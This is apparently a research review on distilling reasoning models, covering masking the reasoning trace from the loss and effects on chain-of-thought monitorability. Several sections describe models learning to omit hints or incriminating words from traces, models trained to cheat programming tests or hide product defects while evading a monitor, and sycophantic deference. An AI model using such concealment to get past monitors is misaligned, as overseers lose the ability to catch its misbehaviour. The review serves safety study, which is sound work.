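A loss on actions alone can teach a small agent a great deal. But Zhao and colleagues did not test combining reinforcement learning with distillation on the whole response, so their results can't show how leaving out the trace affected accuracy. Their reinforcement learning loss also has no action mask, so it probably still trained the traces directly.

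The gain was much smaller when the task was to answer questions by searching for information, where the full method raised the smaller student's average accuracy from 31.6% to 32.4%. Distillation on actions may help most when an agent has to learn what to do in an unfamiliar setting, though Zhao and colleagues did not vary familiarity separately.

Yuan and colleagues report that comparing whole actions works about as well as comparing tokens. But their method also includes the trace in the loss, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by excluding it.

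### Mathematics

No published on-policy experiment in mathematics appears to have masked the whole trace. Several have left other tokens out of the loss, and their results suggest that a student can learn from a small part of a response.

Xiao and colleagues computed the loss on about 36% of the response tokens, chosen for their importance to the reasoning. On AIME 2024, a 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 14.6% before training, 31.3% after training with the loss on every token, and 34.2% with the loss on only the chosen tokens. They also found that a fifth of the tokens supplied about 80% of the training signal.

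Choosing tokens carefully may not be essential. Kaur and colleagues applied the loss only to words that express doubt, such as "wait", and in another run to an equally small random selection of tokens. Even with the random selection, a student could improve somewhat over the starting model.

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares tokens by how unsure the student was when it wrote them. The student had 1.7 billion parameters, and its scores are averages over four competitions.

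| Tokens in the loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.0% |
| All | 38.1% |
| The 20% where the student was least sure | 36.9% |
| The 20% where the student was surest | 37.6% |

Opposite choices of tokens gave similar results, and both kept most of the accuracy gain. But the student wrote only 256 tokens per problem during training, compared with around 20,000 in the tests, so the loss covered only the openings of responses, which for a reasoning model would normally be all trace. These experiments show that a developer can discard most of the loss on the reasoning, but they don't show whether it can discard all of it.

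In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the closest thing to a loss on the answer alone. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with thinking switched off, using a copy with thinking on as the teacher. In one version, the loss covered only the last 10% of each response. This worked as well as a loss on every token when they tested the model with thinking on.

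The original model already averaged 63.1% on three competitions with thinking on, and no version got above 65.3%, so there was very little gain to lose. Giving the teacher the solution to a different problem worked about as well as giving it the right one. When Adhinarta and colleagues tested the students with thinking off, applying the loss to every token raised the average much more, from 19.3% to between 33% and 45%, depending on what the teacher was given. Applying it to only the last 10% gave a much lower average. As in the offline result, a student that does not yet reason well in the mode being tested seems to need training on the reasoning itself.

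In mathematics, a student that reasons well might lose little from leaving its traces out of the loss. But it might also gain little from distillation, because a teacher given the finished trace will correct little in the answer.

A blind teacher would have more to correct, but its corrections could be wrong. Its input has an empty thinking block before the response, which is how Qwen3 switches thinking off, so it would be scoring in the weaker mode. In *Solving Without Stopping*, the 8-billion-parameter teacher averaged 85.7% on three mathematics tests with thinking on and 59.5% with it off. A blind teacher might give a low probability to a correct answer that the student had worked out in its trace, and it would probably give a higher probability to a full worked solution in the visible part. In the office tasks, the blind teacher's input would still include the search results and the earlier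 commands.

Masking could still help small students finish their reasoning. In the same study, the loss covered the whole response, and the students soon closed their traces less often. The share of training responses with a closed trace fell from 62% to 21% for the 4-billion-parameter student within the first ten steps, and from 58% to 11% for the smallest. The smaller students then often failed to give an answer. The standard student had a similar problem on OfficeQA Pro, where 2.1% of turns had an unclosed trace but those turns made up 21.4% of its output. With the blind teacher, such turns made up 1.2% of the output. Masking the trace in mathematics would stop the loss from directly pushing the student towards longer reasoning, so the student might keep more of its existing ability to stop.

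## Distilling with the trace removed altogether

A developer can also switch thinking off during training, so that the student writes no trace. This goes further than the version of Muted Distillation in which the student wrote a trace and the program deleted it before computing the loss.

Developers might remove the trace for two different reasons. Some want to improve the model's visible output without changing its reasoning, so they turn thinking back on after training. Others want to avoid the cost of reasoning, so they train the model to answer without it. The training can look almost the same in both cases, but only the first group's models still write traces that a monitor can read.

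### Self-distillation

Most of the relevant experiments use self-distillation, in which copies of one model serve as teacher and student. If both copies had the same prompt and settings, they would give every token the same probability, so the loss would be zero and the student would learn nothing. The teacher therefore usually gets extra information. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) calls this privileged information and defines it as any signal available in training but not at test time, such as a reference solution or hindsight about the model's own failures.

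Kaur and colleagues gave the teacher a mathematics problem with a full worked solution, and asked it for a response of its own, including its thinking. The student got only the problem. With $c$ for the worked solution, the loss on a response $y$ that the student writes is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}),\ \pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

$D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the teacher's and student's probabilities are from their average. Training updated the student but not the teacher.

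This takes little compute because it needs no larger model. It can also work well on models that do not write a separate trace. In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used it to raise the average score of one such 4-billion-parameter model on three mathematics competitions from 44.0% to 48.0%.

### Training a reasoning model with thinking on or off

Reasoning models fared worse. Kaur and colleagues trained five of them on 15,000 problems with thinking on, so the loss covered their traces. They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), with 16 attempts at each of the 30 problems per competition. Every model's average accuracy fell, by 0.8 to 6.4 points in the main runs.

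| Model | Original | Main run | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | 68.1% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | 59.8% |

All fifteen runs ended below the original model. The drop is clear for the four Qwen models, but the confidence interval for OLMo includes zero.

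Kaur et al. then trained Qwen3-4B on a larger set of about 30,000 problems, once with thinking on and once with it off. He et al. had made much the same comparison. Both studies turned thinking on for every test.

| Study | Test | Original | Trained with thinking on | Trained with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues | AIME 2024 | 72.7% | 66.7% | 73.1% |
| | AIME 2025 | 63.5% | 57.1% | 61.5% |
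| | HMMT 2025 | 41.0% | 35.8% | 42.3% |
| | Average | 59.1% | 53.2% | 59.0% |
| He and colleagues | AIME 2024 | 73.5% | 63.7% | 73.3% |
| | AIME 2025 | 64.7% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 45.8% | 37.5% | 46.6% |
| | Average | 61.3% | 51.7% | 60.5% |

The model in He and colleagues' study lost 9.8, 10.8 and 8.3 points on the three tests when trained with thinking on, but accuracy hardly changed in either study when thinking was off in training. The two thinking-off results are not independent, because the teams overlap and used the same model and source of problems. Kaur and colleagues also repeated some runs, but not the comparison with thinking off.

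Training with thinking off kept the model's accuracy but did not raise it. Adhinarta and colleagues similarly found large gains when they tested their students with thinking off, but very small ones with it on. So what a student learns without a trace may carry over poorly to the responses it gives after one. This would matter to a developer hoping to teach an agent better commands with thinking off and then use it with thinking on. However, neither study tested agents, and a simple lesson such as a command format might carry over more easily than skill at mathematics.

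The traces of the model trained with thinking off may have changed even though its accuracy did not. Training on outputs alone changed the traces in Drori and colleagues' experiments, and Kaur and colleagues reported word counts and trace lengths only for the models trained with thinking on.

These experiments also don't show whether a loss mask would have protected accuracy as well as switching thinking off did. Kaur and colleagues cut off training responses at 4,096 tokens, while the original models averaged about 19,400 tokens on the tests. With thinking on, most training responses were probably cut off before the trace ended, so masking the trace would have left very little to train on.

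### Why a teacher with the solution can harm a trace

Kaur and colleagues think the harm occurs because the teacher gives low probabilities to words that signal doubt, such as "wait", "but" and "maybe". A student without the solution has to try an approach, question it and sometimes backtrack, while a teacher with the solution in its context has little need to do so.

In one example, the student wrote "But wait" while solving for the radius of a circle that touches two concentric circles. The difference between the teacher's log-probability and the student's was −1.96 for "But" and −4.97 for "wait", which means the teacher gave "wait" a probability about 144 times lower than the student did. The student's final answer was wrong, so reconsidering may well have been justified. In a response that reached the right answer, the difference for "but" was −12.70. The researchers selected these examples,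 but a teacher of the same size without the solution tended to favour such words.

The researchers also looked for forks, where the reasoning could go several ways. They defined these as positions where the teacher's most likely next token has a probability below 25%. When they gave the teacher the full solution, the median share of forks in a reasoning model's responses fell from about 8.3% to 3.5%. For a model without a separate trace, the share stayed near 6%, which may be why self-distillation helps such models more reliably.

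The trained students learned to write fewer second thoughts. Across 7,200 pairs of responses from the five models, average length fell from about 19,400 to 15,400 tokens. The frequency of words that mark checking, such as "verify", fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, and words that mark backtracking and hedging became slightly less frequent. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained students did as well as the originals or better. They did worse than the originals when the limit allowed long reasoning, where second thoughts are presumably most useful.

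Kaur and colleagues say their results don't prove what caused the loss of accuracy, but a milder version of the training supports their account. When the teacher saw only the final answer instead of the full solution, the students kept more of their output length and accuracy at long budgets. Some developers already train agents in this milder way. According to the paper, Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 coding model with short hints in the teacher's context.

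Lee and colleagues found a related problem in offline distillation, where traces written with access to the answer taught students to state an answer early and then justify it. In both cases, the student learns to write as though it had information it lacks. Monitors might also lose useful evidence, because the hesitant passages that this training discourages may be where an agent considers whether to cheat. Kaur and colleagues did not test for that.

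### A loss on traces does not always lower accuracy

Kaur and colleagues ran a control that rules out concluding from these results that developers should keep all distillation losses away from traces. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with thinking on under three teachers, applying the loss to the whole response and using the same 4,096-token limit each time.

| Teacher | Sees the worked solution | Student's average accuracy |
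|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student | Yes | 30.8% |

A larger teacher that scored the trace with the same information as the student raised accuracy by two points, though the confidence interval (−0.1 to 4.2) just includes zero. Giving that teacher the solution lowered accuracy by 4.2 points (interval 1.9 to 6.5), which turned the gain into a loss. The evidence for this harm is stronger than the evidence for the original gain.

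Training with the ordinary teacher also barely changed how often the student wrote "wait", from 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens to 3.79. Training with the informed larger teacher lowered the rate to 2.54.

Even an informed teacher does not always lower accuracy. Kaur and colleagues trained OLMo-7B-Think on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and the model's average accuracy over Countdown and the three competitions rose from 67.9% to 69.5%.

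The case for excluding the trace is therefore strongest when the teacher has information that the student will not have in use. Kaur and colleagues report that recent versions of one of the main self-distillation methods turn off the loss on deliberation tokens because training was unstable with it on. This is a rare case in which there are both accuracy and monitoring reasons to keep at least part of the trace out of the loss.

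### Teaching a model to do without its reasoning

Kalwar and colleagues wanted a model to keep the benefits of its reasoning without writing all of it. In their method, masked self-distillation, the student answers with thinking off and learns from a teacher, a fixed copy of the model that is given a fraction $\alpha$ of its own earlier trace. The method uses only traces that led to correct answers.

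If the trace has $m$ tokens, the teacher reads the first $k = \lfloor \alpha m \rfloor$ of them, where the brackets mean rounding down. The loss is the reverse KL:

$$\mathcal{L}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, z_{\le k}, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

With a trace of 2,000 tokens and $\alpha = 0.3$, the teacher is given 600 tokens of reasoning and will tend to continue from there. The student learns to respond as though it had those tokens too, although it is given none of them.

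At $\alpha = 1$, which Kalwar and colleagues call fully masked, the teacher has the whole trace and only needs to give the solution, so the student learns to give it straight away. At $\alpha = 0$, both copies see only the problem, but thinking is on only for the teacher, so the student learns to write out the reasoning from the beginning.

The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on either GSM8K's school arithmetic problems or graph colouring. In graph colouring, the model assigns a colour to each of ten points so that no two connected points share one. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy, averaged over three runs, with the average number of tokens per response in brackets. The mathematics scores are for students trained on GSM8K, and the rest are for students trained on the ordinary graphs.

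| Test | Original, thinking on | Original, thinking off | Fully masked | 70% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.2% (2,332) | 86.1% (258) | 91.4% (302) | 92.9% (1,124) |
| AIME 2025 | 61.1% (18,190) | 18.9% (5,552) | 17.8% (1,609) | 44.4% (13,146) |
| Graph colouring | 91.9% (6,185) | 29.2% (1,576) | 11.5% (67) | 97.5% (3,274) |
| Harder graphs | 45.4% (15,489) | 13.7% (1,254) | 10.5% (66) | 79.5% (6,906) |

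On school arithmetic, the fully masked student closed about two thirds of the accuracy gap between thinking off and thinking on, using about an eighth as many tokens as the thinking model. On AIME, it did no better than the original model with thinking off. This tested whether the skill carries over to much harder problems, and training directly on competition problems might have given a different result.

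On graph colouring, the fully masked student got fewer graphs right than the original model with thinking off. The original still did some working in its visible response, which averaged 1,576 tokens, while the student wrote only about 67, roughly enough to list the colours. Accuracy fell similarly for the larger model, from 33.2% to 22.1%.

Partial masking did much better. On the harder graphs, the 70% masked student scored 34 points higher than the original model with thinking on, and used less than half the tokens. Kalwar and colleagues credit this to training the student on its own responses to this type of problem. But the student with $\alpha = 0$ had the same kind of training and scored only 46.7%, so the masking itself must have contributed. Shorter responses may be part of the reason, since on another set of harder graphs the original often wrote extremely long responses and the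 partly masked students rarely did.

After training on graph colouring, the fully masked student also did fairly well on maths word problems, scoring 87.0% on GSM8K, close to the original model's score with thinking off.

### Memorising a task without writing the steps

Kalwar and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the smaller model on the problems and the teacher's final solutions, without the reasoning traces. On new graphs of the kind it was trained on, it scored 88.7% with 68 tokens per response, nearly as high as the original model did with about 6,000. This result complicates their conclusion that a model cannot fully internalise the reasoning for graph colouring.

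The fine-tuned model's skill was narrow. It scored 11.4% on the harder graphs and zero on GSM8K, where it kept writing until it ran out of tokens. It also trained for far longer than the on-policy student, with 30,000 steps of 16 examples each compared with 200 steps of 16 problems. It had at most 10,000 problems to draw on, so it must have trained on each one about fifty times. The comparison therefore does not show which method is better at removing reasoning given equal training.

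Removing a trace differs from masking it. In Chen and colleagues' offline experiment, the student had the teacher's trace in its input while it learned to predict the answer, and the trace usually contained the answer already. Kalwar and colleagues' fine-tuned student was given only the problem, so it could lower its loss only by getting better at finding the colours without writing any steps.

### What is left for a monitor

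The fully masked student's response to a graph is essentially a list of colours. A monitor can check the list but has no text explaining how the model arrived at it. An agent trained the same way might issue commands without explanation, so the monitor would have only the prompt and the agent's actions to rely on. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, the benefit of reading the trace would be zero because there would be no trace.

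The accuracy results are partly reassuring, because a student that no longer writes out its reasoning may be harder to monitor but is also worse at hard tasks. On AIME, the fully masked student lost most of the ability that the original had with thinking on. This fits the Frontier Model Forum's argument that current models need to write down long chains of dependent steps.

The fine-tuned student learned to do in 68 tokens what the original model could do reliably only after thousands. If a developer trained an agent that heavily on one kind of work, the agent might learn to take a shortcut in that work without writing anything about it. Poor results on other problems would not help a monitor detect that shortcut.

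Partial masking could cause a problem that is harder to notice. Kalwar and colleagues read some of the partly masked students' responses to graph problems and found that they seemed disconnected, as if they began in the middle of the reasoning. A model usually interprets its task and chooses an approach at the start, so a monitor might miss the point at which an agent decided to cheat. The developer might not suspect that anything was missing, because the model would be accurate and still write thousands of tokens of reasoning.

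Whether a monitor loses information depends on how the student reaches its answer without writing out the missing steps. The student may work through them internally, in which case its text leaves out reasoning that affects the answer. Or it may have found a shorter method that doesn't need them, in which case the monitor loses nothing. Kalwar and colleagues favour the first explanation, but they also note that the student's text may not match what the teacher would have written next. They relied on reading selected responses and did not test monitoring.

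A developer may be able to get useful traces from a fully masked student by switching thinking on again. Full masking closely resembles the training that preserved accuracy in Kaur and colleagues' work, since in both the student writes without a trace and the teacher has extra information. Their student could still reason well with thinking on, and so could the student that Adhinarta and colleagues trained. But with thinking on, the student would again generate the tokens that the training was meant to save.

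## Monitorability of traces trained with and without a loss

No published experiment appears to have trained the same student with and without a loss on its trace and compared how well a monitor does with each version. Such a comparison would show whether excluding traces from the loss helps a monitor. The closest evidence comes from studies that trained on traces and then measured something related to monitorability, and from two that trained on traces to improve monitorability.

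### How researchers measure monitorability

Several of these studies use or adapt a set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments that OpenAI published in December 2025. The evaluations are of three kinds. In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt or the environment, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor looks for evidence in the trace that the change affected the model's behaviour. In a process test, the model works on a problem with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and the monitor identifies which steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts something that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

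*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind the tests, scores a monitor by multiplying two rates. *Monitoring Monitorability* calls the result g-mean²:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags nothing has a TPR of zero and one that flags everything has a TNR of zero, so both score zero. A monitor that decides by coin flip scores 0.25.

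More familiar measures depend on how often the model misbehaves, as the blog post *CoT monitorability* (2026) explains. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work. The table shows its scores on two models, one of which cheats ten times as often as the other. F1 combines the share of cheating caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| How often the model cheats | Accuracy | F1 | g-mean² |
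|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 5% | 88.5% | 0.34 | 0.54 |

Distillation can change both how often a student cheats and what it writes about cheating, so a comparison based on accuracy or F1 would mix the two changes.

Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Let $p_0$ be how often it gives that answer without the hint, and $p_1$ how often it does so with the hint. At least a fraction $R = (p_1 - p_0)/p_1$ of the hinted answers must be due to the hint. OpenAI's score therefore divides the observed detection rate by $R$ and caps the result at one.

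Suppose a model chooses the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 60% of the time with it, so $R$ is two thirds. If the monitor flags half of the hinted answers, the adjusted detection rate is $0.5/0.667 = 0.75$. This assumes that every alarm was for an answer that the hint caused. *Learning to Be Monitored* proves that the adjusted rate is an upper bound on the share of such answers that the monitor catches, and derives a lower bound:

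$$\frac{0.5 + 0.667 - 1}{0.667} = 0.25$$

The monitor may therefore be catching between a quarter and three quarters of the answers that the hint caused. Running the test more times would not narrow this range.

Noise is also a problem. Researchers normally drop questions on which the hint had no effect, and if they use the same responses to select and score questions, they tend to keep questions where the effect looked large by chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's test data and a method for dealing with this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer that used the tests, describes sampling 30 responses with each intervention and 30 without, then selecting questions with some responses and scoring them with others.

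### What OpenAI found over training

OpenAI reported that most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable. The main exception was very low monitorability on Scruples, a test of whether sycophantic reasoning shows up in the trace.

OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs. It rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI cautioned that these were only two runs and that much larger ones might be more harmful to monitorability. It has since reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

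*Monitorability as a Free Gift* found a similar pattern in two small models trained with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. The average g-mean² rose by 0.06 to 0.17 over the first 300 steps, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, it changed by −0.04 to 0.09 relative to its earlier peak. Training on tasks that require following detailed instructions improved monitorability most, while training Qwen3-4B on science problems made its traces less monitorable on tests of code and deliberate underperformance. Better reasoning ability did not reliably make traces more monitorable.

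Reinforcement learning of this kind normally updates the trace tokens too, so training was shaping these traces throughout, yet they often became more monitorable. The effect of training on a trace seems to depend on what the training rewards.

### Faithfulness, legibility and length

A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. An unfaithful trace can still help a monitor. For example, an agent might decide to edit a failing test and then write a made-up excuse for doing so, but a monitor that reads the excuse can still learn about the edit.

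Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give an example of monitoring that failed for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. They asked three reasoning models whether pieces of code had security flaws, and had a jury of OpenAI models grade the analyses. The jury had the information it needed (the code, the trace, the answer and the correct answer) but could not use it. For one of the models, it chose the right grade 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, it accepted a false claim that null characters hidden in a string would cause a memory overflow, when the functions involved all stop reading at the same null character.

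In their other case study, a monitor correctly identified when a hint attributed to an authority had changed a model's answer. But a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the result does not show that the trace helped. Comparisons of two distilled students would need the same answer-only baseline, since a student could appear to have monitorable traces when its answers alone reveal the hint's influence.

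Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text. A legible trace might still leave out a step that a monitor needs, so Anwar and colleagues' judge scored completeness as well as readability.

Longer traces are often more monitorable. OpenAI found this when it let the same models think for longer, and also found that a small model thinking for longer could match a larger model's ability while being easier to monitor. But training a model to write more may not have the same effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that allowing longer responses during training may reduce the gain in monitorability even when it improves accuracy.

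### The closest experiment to the missing one

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) compares students trained with and without the reasoning trace in the loss, but it measures only how well they did their task. The students were Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was given a rubric, a list of the criteria for a good response. Students of both sizes scored higher when the trace was left out of the loss.

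The trace made up about 70% of the generated tokens, and without the mask it shifted the students towards the teacher's style of thinking. The teacher had instructions to meet the criteria without referring to them, but its traces routinely went through them one by one, often by number. A student that copied this would refer to a list of criteria it had never been given.

Such traces might mislead a monitor, because they would refer to criteria that played no part in the student's task. Masking the traces from the loss would prevent the student from learning this habit directly. The same researchers could test this by running a monitor on the models they have already trained.

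### Better answers with less reliable reasoning

The clearest evidence that distillation can make written reasoning worse comes from medicine. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a larger model's step-by-step solutions to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A judge, Kimi-K2.6, then checked each step of the fine-tuned model's reasoning separately, given the question, the correct answer and that step. It was instructed to ignore tone and consider only whether the step was factually correct.

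| Measure | Original student | Distilled student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, most common of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% | – |
| Steps with an error | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Steps with an error, where both students were right | 22.1% | 37.5% | – |
| Steps with an error, according to a medical expert | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

The student became more accurate while its reasoning became less reliable. The expert checked only 150 steps, without knowing which model had written them, but ranked the models in the same order. Other AI judges found that errors increased by 7.7 to 19.8 points. Errors also increased in larger Qwen3 students and in a Llama model, but a weaker Mistral model's reasoning improved. The medical pattern did not appear in tests of arithmetic, mathematics and general science.

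Jiang and colleagues suggest that the problem arises when a short answer does little to constrain a long explanation. The answer to a licensing question is a single letter, whereas the explanation contains many claims about symptoms, mechanisms and alternative diagnoses. A capable student can learn to write like an expert without learning the facts behind each claim. Most of the accuracy gain came from questions the student already answered correctly some of the time, and distillation made the correct answer the most common one.

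However, factual reliability and monitorability are different properties. Suppose a student model recommends a drug because it has wrongly learned that the drug is safe, and it states this in its reasoning. A monitor could then see exactly why the student made the recommendation. If the student instead chose the drug for some other reason and added expert-sounding claims afterwards, the monitor would learn much less. Jiang and colleagues did not test which of these was happening.

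They also did not train a student with the reasoning masked. Their results show that a student trained to copy good reasoning can still reason badly, even when the teacher makes far fewer errors than the student. This weakens the assumption that a candid teacher will produce an equally candid student, but we cannot infer from it what masking would have done.

### Control over the trace

Training on traces could also teach a model to control what it writes in them. In an April 2026 note from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, Nishimura-Gasparian tested how little training this takes. He fine-tuned four open-weight reasoning models on 240 examples each. The prompts included an instruction about the trace, such as writing it in capital letters or without commas, and he edited the model's own traces so that they followed the instruction.

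He then tested the models on a different set of instructions. On average, they followed 2.9% of these before fine-tuning and 8.8% afterwards. The two sets overlap a little, but removing the most similar instruction only reduced the increase from 5.9 points to 5.0. The fine-tuned models became better at leaving out particular words, a skill that a model could use to keep incriminating information out of its trace.

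Compliance remained low, and Nishimura-Gasparian says he had not shown a fall in monitorability. The link between control and monitorability is uncertain. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared them across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the type of instruction and the monitorability test. A model might be able to avoid a word when asked without ever hiding evidence.

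The result also applies only indirectly to distillation. These examples taught the models to follow instructions about their traces, which a teacher's ordinary traces don't do. Training on traces that a developer has edited or filtered may be more similar, particularly if the prompts include instructions about how the trace should look. But nobody appears to have measured how well students trained with and without a loss on the trace can control their own traces.

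OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded reasoning traces in some reinforcement learning runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found "no clear reductions in CoT monitorability", but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and still expects that enough pressure on traces would damage monitorability. This is reassuring about small amounts of direct pressure, although grading differs from distillation and OpenAI was investigating its own models.

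### A teacher that does not see the hint

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant or manipulative text appears in the prompt. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) does this with on-policy self-distillation. In the sycophancy experiments, the student gets a multiple-choice question with a misleading hint, such as a user's claim that the answer is C. The teacher is a fixed copy of the model that gets the question without the hint, so the student learns to respond as though the hint were not there.

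Han and colleagues included the reasoning trace in the loss when training Qwen3-8B and Nvidia's Nemotron-30B. They do not specify whether they did so for the third model, gpt-oss-20b, which separates its reasoning from its answer in a different format.

The training reduced how often the models chose the suggested wrong answer, from 16.5% to 8.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 18.8% to 8.9% for Nemotron-30B. An offline version, in which the student copied the teacher's responses, reduced the rates less, to 12.9% and 12.0%.

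Han and colleagues did not measure monitorability, but they published example traces. In one, Qwen3-8B was asked what increases the risk of lung cancer, in a prompt that attributed a wrong answer to a leading expert. Before training, the model's trace cited a study that supported the right answer, questioned why the expert disagreed, and then deferred to the expert. After on-policy training, the model cited the study and answered correctly.

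The original trace was wrong but very easy to monitor, because it stated that the hint had decided the answer. The training discourages statements like this, because a teacher that has not seen the hint will probably give a low probability to "the user says the answer is A", whether the student then follows the hint or rejects it. The student could therefore learn to stop mentioning the hint even when it still follows it. This is an inference from the form of the loss.

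The published examples are mixed. After offline training, Qwen3-8B was given a question about inflation with the hint "THE ANSWER IS C". It chose C and gave an economic argument for it in its trace, without mentioning the hint. But the offline student in the lung cancer example openly deferred to the expert. After on-policy training, gpt-oss-20b mentioned a misleading hint in a physics question and refused to argue for it.

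An intervention test could settle whether masking the trace from the loss affects monitorability. It would compare how often traces trained with and without a loss reveal the hint's influence when the student still gives the hinted answer. Masking would remove the teacher's direct pressure against mentioning the hint. It might also make the training less effective, because if the teacher's input includes the student's trace, a hint mentioned there could lead the teacher to correct the answer less.

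### Training traces to help a monitor

The strongest evidence that a loss on traces can help monitoring comes from two October 2026 papers. Both papers trained models specifically to write more informative traces, which is not a goal of ordinary distillation.

*Learning to Be Monitored* used pairs of prompts that differ by one addition, such as a new piece of evidence, a suggested answer, a request to underperform or an incentive to deceive. It tried three ways to get the student to explain in its trace how the addition affected its response. In offline self-distillation, the student copied traces and answers from a version of itself that had extra guidance about what to explain. In reinforcement learning, it was rewarded when its trace accounted for its answer. In on-policy self-distillation, a teacher with extra guidance scored the student's responses, and the loss covered only the trace.

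The table gives scores out of 100 on twelve intervention tasks, with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor. Each cell gives the score computed with the upper bound on detection, then the score computed with the lower bound.

| Student | Original | Offline self-distillation | Reinforcement learning | On-policy self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.9 / 69.4 | 83.0 / 78.2 | 83.8 / 83.1 | 82.5 / 72.9 |
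| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.5 / 68.3 | 75.5 / 72.3 | 74.3 / 68.4 | 74.5 / 70.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, 24B | 45.8 / 36.6 | 65.3 / 50.6 | 76.3 / 61.6 | 57.2 / 45.8 |

With two other monitors included, there were 27 comparisons with the original models. The upper score rose in all of them and the lower score in 26. But some gains were tiny, and each method had only one training run per student. The methods also used different amounts of data and tuning, so the table does not show which method is best.

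In one example, the researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B how it would advertise a privacy app that secretly collects user data, and added that honesty might lead to fewer downloads and the loss of a promotion. In its trace, the original model rejected the idea of deceiving users, but it still promoted the app's privacy in its answer. Across four samples, two of the three monitors never detected the influence of the added pressure, and the third detected it once. After each kind of training, the model still misleadingly promoted the app's privacy, but in its traces it connected this to the pressure, and every monitor detected the influence in all four samples.

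In the reinforcement learning method, a response earns a reward of +4 if it does what the added pressure encourages and the trace explains why, −2 if only one of these is true, and 0 if neither is. Worryingly, when the pressure encourages deception, the model earns more for deception it plans openly in the trace than for an honest answer. A developer would need some other training to discourage the deception itself.

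The on-policy method applies its loss to the trace but not the answer, which is almost the reverse of trace exclusion. The study did not test trace exclusion, so it shows that a suitable loss on traces can improve monitorability, but not how removing that loss affects it. It also did not test whether the students would remain easy to monitor if instructed to hide their reasoning.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues used their estimate of mutual information to reward traces that made the output more predictable. They used no monitor or extra guidance in training. They applied the reward only to the trace tokens and concentrated on the least informative traces. A separate penalty, applied only to the output tokens, discouraged changes in how the model responds after a given trace. This makes it harder for the model to raise its score by inventing a private code.

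They tested the method on models whose traces they had deliberately made less informative. One had learned to cheat on programming tests while evading a monitor. Another had been trained on documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers and described a monitor that would check its traces for signs of concealment.

| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Cheating | 86.3% | 26.6% |
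| | Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| | False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer support | Denying a real defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| | Denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The method raised the programming model's g-mean² (its detection rate multiplied by its rate of correct clearances) from about 0.01 to 0.36. On difficult science questions, it also recovered 56% of the monitorability that GPT-OSS-120B's compressed traces had lost, while keeping 80% of the token savings.

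The models' behaviour changed along with their traces, so some of the improvement may have come from models behaving well where they had previously hidden misbehaviour. Anwar and colleagues found that this change explained most of the programming model's improvement in correct solutions. The detection rates cover only the misbehaviour that remained, which may have been easier to catch.

In a further experiment that partly addresses this, they trained an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on three sets of harmful requests and had monitors predict from partial traces whether its response would be unsafe. On one set, the share of unsafe responses rose only from 21.9% to 22.8%, but one monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its TPR and TNR, rose from 64.5% to 69.8%. The traces therefore seem to have become somewhat more informative without a large change in behaviour.

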